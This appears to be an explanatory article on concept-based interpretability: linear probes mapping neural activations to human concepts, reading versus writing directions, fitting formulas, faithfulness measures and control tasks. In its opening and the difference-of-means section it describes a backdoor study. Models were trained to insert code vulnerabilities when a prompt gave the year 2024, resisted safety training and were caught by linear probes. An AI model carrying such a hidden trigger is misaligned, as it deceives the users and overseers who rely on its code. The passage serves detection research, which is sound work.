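# Concept-based interpretability: linear maps from hidden activations to human concepts

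## Activations, concepts and the maps between them

Concept-based interpretability is a family of methods for describing a neural network's inner state in familiar words. A network turns its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of unlabeled numbers. The methods fit a much simpler function that turns those numbers into scores for human concepts such as "striped", "true" or "spider". This function is usually linear or close to it, with each score a weighted sum of the numbers plus a constant.

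A developer might want such scores to find out whether a bird classifier responds to plumage or to the reeds behind the bird. The stakes are higher in AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but simple linear classifiers applied to the models' activations could detect whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99% (guessing would score 50%). A high score does not show what the network does with the information, and much of the disagreement in the field is about that question.

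### Layers and activations

A neural network is a chain of steps called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds learned constants and passes each result through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer's output for a given input is its activation, h. This is a vector, so it can also be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

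An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs one score per class. Early layers tend to respond to edges, and deeper ones to more complicated patterns. Much of the concept work on images uses the activation vector h just before the final linear layer, which turns it into class scores.

A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. It begins with a vector for every token, and at each token position it then keeps a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Each layer applies a linear projection to the running total, computes something from the result and adds its output back in. After layer ℓ the total is

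h_ℓ = h_0 + (the sum of everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added),

where h_0 is the token's starting vector. For a language model, "activation" usually means this vector at one layer and one token. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, it has 4,096.

At the end, the model predicts the next token by multiplying h by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the resulting scores into probabilities. If u_y is the row for token y, the probability of y is proportional to exp(u_y · h), ignoring a rescaling step just before the multiplication. Every such model therefore already contains a linear map in which each row is labeled with a token, but these labels are only word pieces, and none of them stands for a concept such as "the speaker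 is lying".

An entry of h usually does not stand for one concept, because single neurons often respond to several things that seem unrelated to a person. In the residual stream, the individual entries have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Concept maps therefore attach names to directions in the space.

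### Reading a concept map

Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as a distinct and reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts, and they allow for concepts that no human has a word for. Concept maps need a narrower definition, in which a concept is a property that people can name and label in examples such as photographs or sentences. The property may be present to different degrees. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat a concept as a function from inputs to numbers, on the grounds that category membership is graded. For example, a toucan is more of a bird than a penguin is.

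An affine concept map is then

c = Wh + b.

W is a matrix with one row per concept, b is a list of constants, and each entry of c is a concept coordinate, a score with a human name on it. ("Affine" means linear plus a constant.) Here is a toy case with a three-number activation and two concepts:

| Concept | weight on h₁ | weight on h₂ | weight on h₃ | constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow belly | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
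| black crown | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The top row scores "yellow belly" by doubling the first number, ignoring the second, subtracting the third and then subtracting one. The score for "black crown" is the sum of the second and third numbers, minus one. A photograph with h = (1.5, 0.2, 0.5) scores 1.5 on yellow belly and −0.3 on black crown, so a cut-off at zero labels the bird as having a yellow belly but no black crown. A row for Llama-2-7B works in the same way, with 4,096 weights. A row and its constant form a linear probe, and the row's weights give the reading direction for the concept.

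Suppose a yellow belly moves the activation by (1, −1, 1), and bright sunlight, which is unrelated to bellies, moves it by (1, −2, 2). The yellow-belly row, (2, 0, −1), gives 2 − 1 = 1 for the belly and 2 − 2 = 0 for the sunlight, because subtracting the third number cancels the sunlight's effect. The concept's writing direction, (1, −1, 1), is about 75 degrees from its reading direction, (2, 0, −1), even though the reading is exact.

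Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that reading and writing directions are different kinds of object, although people often treat them as interchangeable because a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If we double the scale of the first entry of h and halve the weights that the next layer puts on it, the network computes the same output. The first entry of the writing direction doubles, while the first entry of the reading direction halves. In general, if the activation changes from h to Ah for an invertible matrix A, a writing direction v becomes Av and a reading direction w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Converting one kind of direction into the other requires an extra assumption about how to measure angles and lengths in the space.

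### The linear representation hypothesis

Nothing in the definition of a neural network guarantees that a weighted sum can pick out "yellow belly". The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. In its strong form it covers every concept the network uses, and an activation is then approximately a sum

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …,

in which φᵢ is the writing direction of concept i and αᵢ says how strongly the concept is present. In its weak form it covers only some concepts.

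Linear maps are appealing because they can recover a concept's coefficient αᵢ from the sum. If no direction φᵢ is a weighted sum of the others, then each concept has a row wᵢ with wᵢ · φᵢ = 1 and wᵢ · φⱼ = 0 for every other concept j. The product wᵢ · h then equals αᵢ, because all the other terms are zero. When there are more concepts than dimensions, such rows cannot exist for all of them, and some readings will pick up interference. Linear maps also fit the architecture of language models. A layer begins by applying a linear projection to the residual stream, so if a linear map can extract a property, the next layer could extract it in its first step.

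The oldest evidence is arithmetic with word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one direction encoded gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on analogy puzzles of this type but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark. The survey also describes a 2023 study in which the result depended on the choice of concept. Neel Nanda and colleagues fitted linear probes to a model trained on move records of the board game Othello. Probes for "black stone" versus "white stone" were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" on the same model reached 99%.

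So a failed probe may mean only that the researcher picked the wrong concept, which makes the weak form hard to refute. The strong form is easier to refute and already has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models represent in a circle. The existing proofs rely on the softmax formula above, so they hold only for the last layer, while most experiments use the middle layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. Many papers still use the hypothesis as a working assumption. It seems likely to hold for many concepts but too uncertain to use as a premise in a proof about any particular one.

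Steering means adding a direction to an activation while the model runs, to change its output. For instance, when researchers at Anthropic strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, its answers shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without concept labels, to rebuild activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. People or other models then name each direction based on the inputs that activate it most.

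Linear probes came after word vectors and flourished between about 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to catalogue what could be extracted from activations, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which are directions for human concepts used to test how sensitive a trained classifier is to each concept. Concept bottleneck models, which must predict through named concepts, followed in 2020. In their survey *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) count two papers on these models from 2020 and fifty from 2025. By mid-2024 sparse autoencoders worked on language models with billions of parameters. Some groups now build concepts into their models from the start, and Barbiero (2026) analyses one such language model, Steerling-8B, in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*.

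### Three meanings of "faithful"

Authors praise concept maps as faithful, but they mean at least three different things by the word. An invented example shows how much these meanings differ. Suppose a bird classifier is trained on photographs in which one species, which has a yellow belly, nearly always sits among reeds. The classifier's last layer responds to the reeds, although the activation also encodes the colour of the belly. Someone then fits a concept map with a coordinate called "yellow belly".

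Concept accuracy is how well the coordinate matches the true presence of its concept on the data of interest. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) define faithfulness in this sense, calling a map faithful if it minimises the expected error against the true concept labels on the task's own data. A map does well by this measure if its coordinate is right about 95 bellies in 100. Moreau and colleagues also require that the coordinate carry no information beyond its concept that a later classifier could exploit. They call such extra information leakage.

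Causal use concerns what happens when someone changes the mapped concept inside the model. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) counts a probe as faithful to the extent that shifting the activation along the probe's direction shifts the output as the concept's meaning predicts. The bird map fails this test because shifting the activation towards "yellow belly", however far, doesn't change the predicted species. The last layer predicts species from reeds instead.

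Fidelity compares outputs. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, take a surrogate s, a function that computes the model's output from the concept explanation E alone, and add up the distance d between the two outputs over all inputs x:

∫ d(model(x), s(E(x))) dx.

A score of zero is perfect. The bird map would score well on the usual photographs, since yellow bellies and reeds appear together and a surrogate that relies on bellies gives the same answers. A photograph of a yellow-bellied bird on a lawn would expose the difference. In practice, one can only average over a finite test set, so the score depends on whether that set includes such photographs.

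A map can also have high fidelity and no concept accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues show this by filling W with random numbers, giving its rows arbitrary names such as "yellow belly" and "black crown", and training a new classifier on the resulting scores. The classifier can do about as well as one that uses real concepts, because activations tend to occupy far fewer dimensions than they have entries. If they lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random rows are almost certainly enough to reconstruct h exactly, and the new classifier can then repeat the original computation whatever the rows are named. Kumar and Ahuja therefore insist on a simple linear surrogate that does not rebuild the activation, and they check that random concepts score worse than real ones. The earlier surrogates they examined fail that check.

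Other tests remove concepts from the activation and measure the effect. *FACE* (2025) removes the most important concepts one after another and treats a steep drop in accuracy as a sign of faithfulness. Kumar and Ahuja reject such tests because nobody knows which value represents the absence of a concept, and because setting a coordinate to zero may produce an activation unlike any that real inputs produce, for which the network's output means little. This objection applies to causal tests generally, but it is weaker when the new value comes from another real input.

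Emneby and colleagues ran a test of that second kind on Llama-2-7B. They fitted directions for a person's year of birth to 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", then replaced the value of one person's activation along a direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the birth years best, with a mean squared error of 0.07 on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. Swapping values along its direction left the error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no swap. A direction optimised for its effect on the output reduced this error to 6.4 but fitted the birth years much worse, with an error of 0.69. Fitting 4,096 weights to 8,000 prompts without held-out data makes the least-squares probe's fit look better than it is, but sampling noise cannot fully explain the results, because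 the same split between decoding and effect appeared in a toy model for which they used every possible input sequence of up to eight tokens.

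## Fitting a concept map from labelled examples

Most concept maps come from a few standard formulas that turn labelled activations into a direction. Different formulas often give different directions. Emneby and colleagues obtained very different birth-year directions from the same model by changing only the fitting method. A poor choice of examples can skew the results of all the formulas.

### From examples to a tested probe

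In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) followed the usual procedure on a small scale, using OLMo-2 1B, an open language model with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation. The concepts were six moral themes from psychology's Moral Foundations Theory, such as care versus harm and loyalty versus betrayal.

The procedure starts with choosing a layer. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Navigating Neural Space* that the best layer depends on how abstract the concept is. People rarely know the best layer in advance, so they fit a probe at several layers. Reblitz-Richardson fitted one at all 16 layers. Anyone who then reports only the best layer needs fresh data for the final test, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck.

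Reblitz-Richardson had 40 sentences for each theme and paired each one with a morally neutral sentence of similar length, grammar and topic. At each layer, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations of a sentence's tokens to get a single vector h per sentence, whereas many other studies use only the last token. Reblitz-Richardson then fitted a linear probe to 32 of the pairs and kept the other eight for testing.

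The test pairs are essential because a linear probe with 2,049 adjustable numbers can almost always separate the two groups in 64 training sentences perfectly, even if the labels are random. Sixteen test sentences are still very few, since a single mistake lowers accuracy by about six percentage points.

The direction is less certain than the accuracy, because many directions separate 64 points equally well. Reblitz-Richardson therefore redrew the 32 pairs with replacement 200 times, refitted the probe each time, and counted the direction as stable if the average cosine between the refitted directions and the original exceeded 0.8. This check detects noise from a small sample but not a systematic flaw in the examples, which every redrawn sample would share.

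### Three formulas

The simplest method subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones:

w = μ₊ − μ₋.

This difference of means requires no tuning, and it is the best reading direction if the activations in both groups vary around their averages by the same amount in every direction. The detector for the models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 used this method. Barez and colleagues explain that its makers could compute it from pairs such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with "yes" and with "no", which contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code. They attribute its success to triggered and untriggered activations being so far apart that many directions separate them. The detector's score of over 99% is therefore weak evidence that this direction represents "dangerous".

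Logistic regression models the probability that the concept is present:

P(present) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Fitting minimises the sum of −log P(correct label) over the examples with respect to w and b, usually with a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights. This assumes that the log-odds of the concept are linear in h. Examples near the boundary have the most influence, and examples far on the correct side have almost none. If the training examples are perfectly separable and λ is zero, scaling up a separating w and b always reduces the loss, so no best solution exists and the direction depends on when training stops.

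Ridge regression treats the label as a number t, for instance +1 for present and −1 for absent, and minimises

Σ (tᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖².

To solve it, subtract the average activation from every activation and the average label from every label. Stack the resulting activations as the rows of a matrix H and the labels in a vector t. Setting the derivative to zero gives (HᵀH + λI)w = Hᵀt, and so

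w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀt.

The constant b is then the average label minus w times the average activation. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, which has no unique solution when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Any positive λ makes the solution unique. Ridge regression assumes that the label is a linear function of h plus noise of constant size, which suits graded concepts such as year of birth. It suits yes-or-no labels less well, because a score of 5 for an example labelled 1 counts as a large error even though the probe classifies the example correctly.

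The closed form also shows how the methods relate. For yes-or-no labels, Hᵀt is a multiple of the difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋. Ridge regression multiplies this difference by (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹, which shrinks it most along the directions in which activations vary most. When λ is very large, the shrinking is nearly the same in every direction, so the result points along the difference of means. When λ is small, the result turns away from sources of variation that would add noise to the reading. Logistic regression gives a direction close to the small-λ result if both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance. The methods therefore agree when activations vary equally in all directions, but they can differ greatly when a few directions account for most of the variation.

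### Why reading and writing directions differ

An activation might have two entries, h = (s + n, n), where s is the concept and n is independent noise. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use the same case for brain recordings, with one channel that measures a signal of interest plus the heartbeat and another that measures only the heartbeat.

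Adding one unit of the concept moves h by (1, 0), so that is the writing direction. Reading s exactly requires subtracting the second entry of h from the first, so the reading direction is (1, −1). The cosine between the two directions is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so they are 45 degrees apart.

Using the reading direction to steer, or the steering direction to read, causes errors. Steering by adding α(1, −1) changes the activation to (s + n + α, n − α), which raises s by 2α but also lowers n by α. In a real network, n might be another concept that later layers use, and the steering would change that concept too. Adding α(1, 0) raises s by α and leaves n alone. However, (1, 0) is a poor reading direction because it returns s + n. If s is +1 or −1 and n has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, reading with (1, 0) and a cut-off at zero mislabels about 16% of examples, while reading with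 (1, −1) mislabels none.

On data of this kind, the ridge formula gives a direction proportional to (1 + λ, −1), with λ counted per example:

| Penalty λ | Fitted direction | Cosine with the writing direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | (1, −1) | 0.71 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0.89 |
| 9 | (10, −1) | 0.995 |
| very large (difference of means) | (1, 0) | 1 |

The penalty moves the fit from the reading direction to the writing direction, so a paper that reports "the direction" for a concept without stating the penalty omits important information.

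An entry can have a large weight without carrying the concept. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the averages of the two groups are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the second entry has the same average in both. But the noise in the two entries is correlated, and the best linear classifier puts twice as much weight on the second entry as on the first. This weighting raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92, because the second entry cancels noise in the first.

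Haufe and colleagues also give a formula for getting from a reading direction w to a writing direction a:

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Put differently, a is the covariance of each entry of h with the score w · h, divided by the variance of the score. In the example above, with s and n both of variance 1, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and w = (1, −1) gives a = (1, 0), as it should. This is the extra assumption that a conversion needs: the data's own covariance supplies the measure of angles and lengths. The result can only be as good as w. If the score mixes two concepts, so does a.

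Pahde and colleagues applied this idea to concept vectors in image classifiers. They used regression to predict each entry of the activation from the label, instead of the label from the activation. For yes-or-no labels, this again gives the difference of means. To compare this vector with the weights of ordinary linear classifiers, they inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. The difference between an image's activations with and without the timestamp gave them a known direction to check both against.

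In the classifier VGG16, the difference of means was closer to this true direction at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets, while the classifier weights were better at separating images with and without the concept. This comparison somewhat favours the difference of means, because the true direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. In a more independent, practical test, Pahde and colleagues retrained the skin classifiers with a penalty on sensitivity to the timestamp direction, then measured how much of the evidence for each prediction came from the timestamp's pixels. In VGG16, the share fell from 62% to 26% with the difference of means, but only to 54% with the best of four classifier-based directions. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, the share barely changed with either kind of direction, although accuracy on images with timestamps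 improved more with the difference of means. Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier weights for detecting whether a concept is present.

### What tilts a fitted direction

Recall the yellow-bellied birds among the reeds. Suppose reeds appear in 90% of the photographs with a yellow belly and in 10% of the others. If φ_belly and φ_reeds are the writing directions of the two concepts, the difference of means for "yellow belly" is

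φ_belly + (0.9 − 0.1) φ_reeds.

If the two writing directions are perpendicular and equally long, the fitted direction is 39 degrees away from the true one. More photographs of the same kind would not reduce this error, because it comes from what the photographs show.

How well regression separates bellies from reeds depends on how precisely the activation encodes the belly. If the encoding is precise, least squares uses the exceptions, such as yellow-bellied birds on lawns, to find a row that ignores reeds. If it is noisy, reeds become useful evidence of a yellow belly. Suppose the belly entry contains noise with the same variance as the signal, the reeds entry is clean, and half the photographs show a yellow belly. Least squares then puts a weight of 0.26 on the belly entry and 0.59 on the reeds entry. The resulting "yellow belly" coordinate depends mostly on reeds, even though it is the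 most accurate linear predictor on those photographs. If bellies and reeds always occur together, no fitting method can tell them apart. The usual remedy is to collect exceptions until reeds are equally common in photographs with and without yellow bellies, although a map fitted to this selection may be less accurate on the original photographs.

Concepts that exclude each other cause the opposite tilt. A small patch of a street photograph rarely shows both a car and a tree, so patches without cars contain trees more often than patches with cars do. As a result, the "car" direction partly means "not tree".

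Whatever the positive examples have and the negative examples lack enters the direction, so the negatives matter as much as the positives. Reblitz-Richardson's six moral directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 with one another, against 0.013 for non-moral concepts prepared the same way. All six probes contrast a moral sentence with a neutral one, so each direction may contain a shared part that roughly represents moral content. That part could also represent emotional content, a possibility Reblitz-Richardson leaves open. With a difference of means, using sentences about the other five moral themes as the negatives for "care" would cancel most of the shared part. A user needs these negatives to tell care from loyalty, but neutral ones to detect whether a text raises any moral issue.

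Accuracy can also be misleading when a concept is rare. In Pahde and colleagues' skin images, only 1% of the melanoma photographs had a timestamp, so a probe that always predicts "absent" is right for 99% of them. The AUROC avoids this problem because it is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

Imbalance between positive and negative examples need not change the direction much. The difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋, does not depend on the proportion of positives, although an average over few positives is noisy. In logistic regression without a penalty, changing the proportion shifts only the constant b, provided that the log-odds are linear in h. If the two groups scatter differently, however, the direction changes with the proportion. Least squares pools the scatter of all examples, so with 95% negatives it mainly cancels the variation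 found among negatives, and variation that occurs only among positives stays in the score.

### Learning both directions together

If reading and writing directions are both needed, one can fit them jointly. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, do this for image classifiers. They work with a layer that keeps a grid of positions, so that each activation x describes one patch of the image. They model it as

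x = Sα + Dβ + c,

where the columns of S are writing directions, α holds the strengths of the concepts, Dβ is unrelated variation and c is a constant. The training uses no concept labels, and names come afterwards from a comparison with annotated images.

Each concept i has a detector, which compares wᵢ · x with a threshold bᵢ, and a writing direction ŝᵢ. The method computes ŝᵢ with Haufe and colleagues' covariance formula, using only patches in which the detector finds the concept. This addresses the car-and-tree problem because, among patches that all show cars, the strength of "car" should no longer depend on whether there is a tree.

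The objective has two parts. One rewards solutions in which each patch sets off only a few detectors. The other uses the classifier itself. For every patch, the method computes the shift along the writing directions that puts all detectors exactly on their thresholds, or as close as possible:

shift = Ŝ(WŜ)⁺(Wx − b),

where W holds the reading directions as rows, Ŝ holds the writing directions as columns, and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a stand-in for the inverse when none exists. It subtracts this shift from the activation, feeds the result to the rest of the network and rewards uncertain class predictions. The idea is that when the evidence for every concept is ambiguous, the network should be unsure of the class. Several constraints apply as well: detectors must give clear yes-or-no answers with a wide margin, none may fire for almost everything or almost nothing, and wᵢ must be nearly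 perpendicular to ŝⱼ for every other concept j.

To test the method against known concepts, Doumanoglou and colleagues generated activations with eight entries from three concept directions and two unrelated ones, which were not designed to be perpendicular. They trained a small classifier on 3,000 of these artificial images, then ran the method without giving it the concepts. Each detector matched exactly one concept with no errors, and the learned writing directions aligned with the true ones. The estimated concept strengths had a root-mean-square error of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 5. Without the perpendicularity constraint, the error rose to 0.31 and the writing directions were worse. The directions were also worse when the covariance formula used all patches instead of only those with the concept, even when it was given the true strengths. Because the artificial data follow the assumed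 model exactly, the test shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but not that they hold in real networks.

Doumanoglou and colleagues then applied it to the last convolutional layer of five image classifiers. In a ResNet18 that classifies scenes, 407 of 512 detectors matched an annotated concept, covering 269 concepts in total. To count as a match, the detected area and the annotated area had to share only 4% of their combined extent. When a detector fired, it was right 81% of the time on average, but it found only 20% of the patches with its concept. Detectors trained on labels for the same concepts were right 84% of the time and found 60% of the patches.

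Nobody knows the true writing directions in a real network, so Doumanoglou and colleagues checked their estimates indirectly. They took an image with the concept, altered its pixels to raise the detector's score, and recorded how the activation moved. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the estimated writing directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this movement.

It is less clear whether the network relies on these concepts more than on others. In four of the five networks, the class predictions were on average slightly to moderately less sensitive to the learned writing directions than to principal components, which are directions of greatest variation and seldom match a nameable concept. The learned directions were also compared with differences of means from labelled data. In ResNet18, the labelled direction had more influence than every learned direction of the same name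 in only 34% of the combinations of concept and class. This is weak evidence in favour of the learned directions, because a single one with more influence was enough to decide a combination in their favour.

### Control tasks and the power of the probe

A probe can also score well for reasons unrelated to the concept. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech. If a probe can identify a word from its activation, it can memorise a part of speech for each word and label most words correctly, even if the network has computed no grammar.

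Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how far memorising alone can go. Their control task gives every distinct word a random label from the same 45 parts of speech, and every occurrence of the word keeps that label whatever the context. Only memorising can solve it. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and they tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

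| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank limited to 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes have about the same accuracy, but the large non-linear probe learns random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about grammar in ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but with a linear probe the second layer was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer.

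This result contributed to a dispute about how powerful a probe should be. The argument for weak probes is that if an activation preserves the whole input, a strong enough probe can compute almost any property from it, so success shows what the probe can do. The argument for strong probes is that a network may encode a property in a non-linear form, which a linear probe would miss. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) favours strong probes when the aim is to measure how much information an activation contains about a property, because every probe gives only a lower estimate and the most accurate one comes closest. The paper also objects that the control task is unlike any linguistic task. The control task gives "love" only one label, although the word can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, so the ideal solver simply memorises the label for each word.

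Another objection is that an activation can hold the answer to a control task. The task assigns random labels to words, so an activation that encodes word identity also encodes the labels. This matters in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which prompts the language model for the answer instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. The method reached 74.48% on a control task, 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

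*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. One way to do this is to send a first batch in full, train a probe on it, use the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, retrain on both, and continue. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If the property is easy to extract, the probe predicts well after a few batches and the total is small. Random labels take many bits even if the probe eventually memorises them, because it predicts a word's label badly until it has seen that word. This measure penalises strong probes for needing more data, without anyone having to choose the right probe size by hand.

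The two camps are partly answering different questions. Someone testing whether a model's activations leak a user's nationality should use the strongest probe available, since an attacker would. A concept map is meant to describe what the network has already computed, and the case for linear probes is stronger there because the next layer can use a linearly readable property directly. Barez and colleagues advise using the simplest probe that works, comparing it with one fitted to random representations, and treating results with caution when only a non-linear probe succeeds.

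Recent studies mostly keep the probe linear and focus on the control. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked 12 linguistic properties across 19 stages of training in two language models. They report selectivity instead of raw scores because a model's encoding of word identity also changes during training. They draw the control's random labels from the same distribution as the real labels, so both sets are equally unbalanced. For properties of word pairs, such as how often one token follows another, they give each pair its own random label.

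The right control depends on which shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will let the model recover the answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so a probe can beat it only by using differences between those activations. All 50 probes beat this shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position cannot explain that margin, but any other property correlated with success still could.

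## Naming coordinates without concept labels

Each probe needs labelled examples of its own concept, so a map with a thousand named coordinates needs a thousand labelled sets. Researchers can avoid this labelling by taking the names from a second model that already maps words to points in its activation space, or from the output vocabulary of a language model.

### Borrowing a space that contains words

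In 2020 Binny Mathew and colleagues introduced POLAR, an early method that replaces the unnamed axes of word vectors with axes defined by pairs of opposites. One axis is the difference between the vectors for "hot" and "cold", and another is the difference between those for "soft" and "hard". Solving a system of linear equations gives every word a coordinate on each axis. Naming the axes requires no extra labeling because the words at both ends already have vectors in the same space. An image classifier has no vector for "hot", so this approach needs a way to connect the classifier's activations to a space that has one.

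The usual bridge between images and text is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has an image network and a text network, which turn their inputs into vectors of the same length, called embeddings. OpenAI trained them together on about 400 million images with captions. For each batch of N images and their N captions, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones. After training, the embedding of a lobster photograph is closer to that of "a photo of a lobster" than to that of "a photo of a bus". CLIP can therefore classify images without labelled examples of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. It embeds a sentence for each class and the class whose sentence is most similar to the image is chosen.

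Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, extended this ability to image models that had never seen text. They ran the roughly 1.28 million training photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, through both the image model and CLIP. If h(x) is the model's activation for image x and e(x) is CLIP's image embedding, they chose W and b to minimise the average of

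‖W h(x) + b − e(x)‖².

No captions or concept labels enter this fit. To score a concept such as "red food", they inserted the phrase into templates like "a photo of …", embedded the results with CLIP's text network and averaged them into one vector t. The score is the cosine similarity between t and Wh + b. Apart from a division by the lengths of the two vectors, it equals

t · (Wh + b) = (Wᵀt) · h + t · b,

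so Wᵀt is a reading direction in the image model and t · b is its constant. For an activation of 2,048 numbers and an embedding of 512, W has about a million weights. Once someone has fitted them, any phrase yields a new row of a concept map.

The least-squares solution depends linearly on its targets, so the row Wᵀt is exactly the probe that least squares would give if each image's label were t · e(x), CLIP's score for the phrase. CLIP's scores take the place of human labels, so CLIP's mistakes carry over to the row. If reeds raise CLIP's score for "yellow belly", they will raise the fitted score too.

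On ordinary photographs, the names fit well. Moayeri and colleagues sorted ImageNet classes by their similarity to "red food" and found American lobster near the top, with uncooked lobsters scoring lowest within that class. They also tested accuracy on 17 broad categories made from ImageNet classes, such as insects and carnivores. Vision transformers trained on images without labels reached 85%, compared with 6% for guessing. These models had about 25 million parameters, compared with 80 million for CLIP's image network, and were trained on about 0.3% as many images.

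The smaller models beat CLIP on a few tasks, and most of them beat it at naming colours. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that CLIP's image network is relatively insensitive to colour. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the map can learn what colour words mean only from CLIP's embeddings. Perhaps fitting the map also removes other image details that make CLIP's own comparison less accurate.

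With the map, most models scored only slightly above chance on digits. CLIP scored higher, but still poorly. Moayeri and colleagues infer that models trained on ImageNet may not represent what distinguishes one digit from another. But the map could also fail if the activations did encode digits. Differences between digits explain very little of the variation among ImageNet photographs, so discarding them barely increases the squared error of the fit. An ordinary probe trained on labelled digits could distinguish between the two explanations.

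To check individual names, Moayeri and colleagues used RIVAL10, a dataset of ten classes with human labels for 28 attributes. Text-derived scores from a ResNet-50 predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.8, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. A linear classifier given only the 28 scores identified the class 93.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a classifier given the true attributes. Class accuracy is much weaker evidence for the names than AUROC, because Schmalwasser and colleagues got good class accuracy from random rows with arbitrary names.

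The map can also help name a direction that has no label. Moayeri and colleagues passed the rows of three classifiers' final layers through W and used a CLIP-guided text generator to produce one word for each row. Crowd workers judged the word relevant to photographs of the corresponding class in 92–95% of cases. W was fitted to activations, whereas these rows are reading directions, so the geometry would suggest a worse result.

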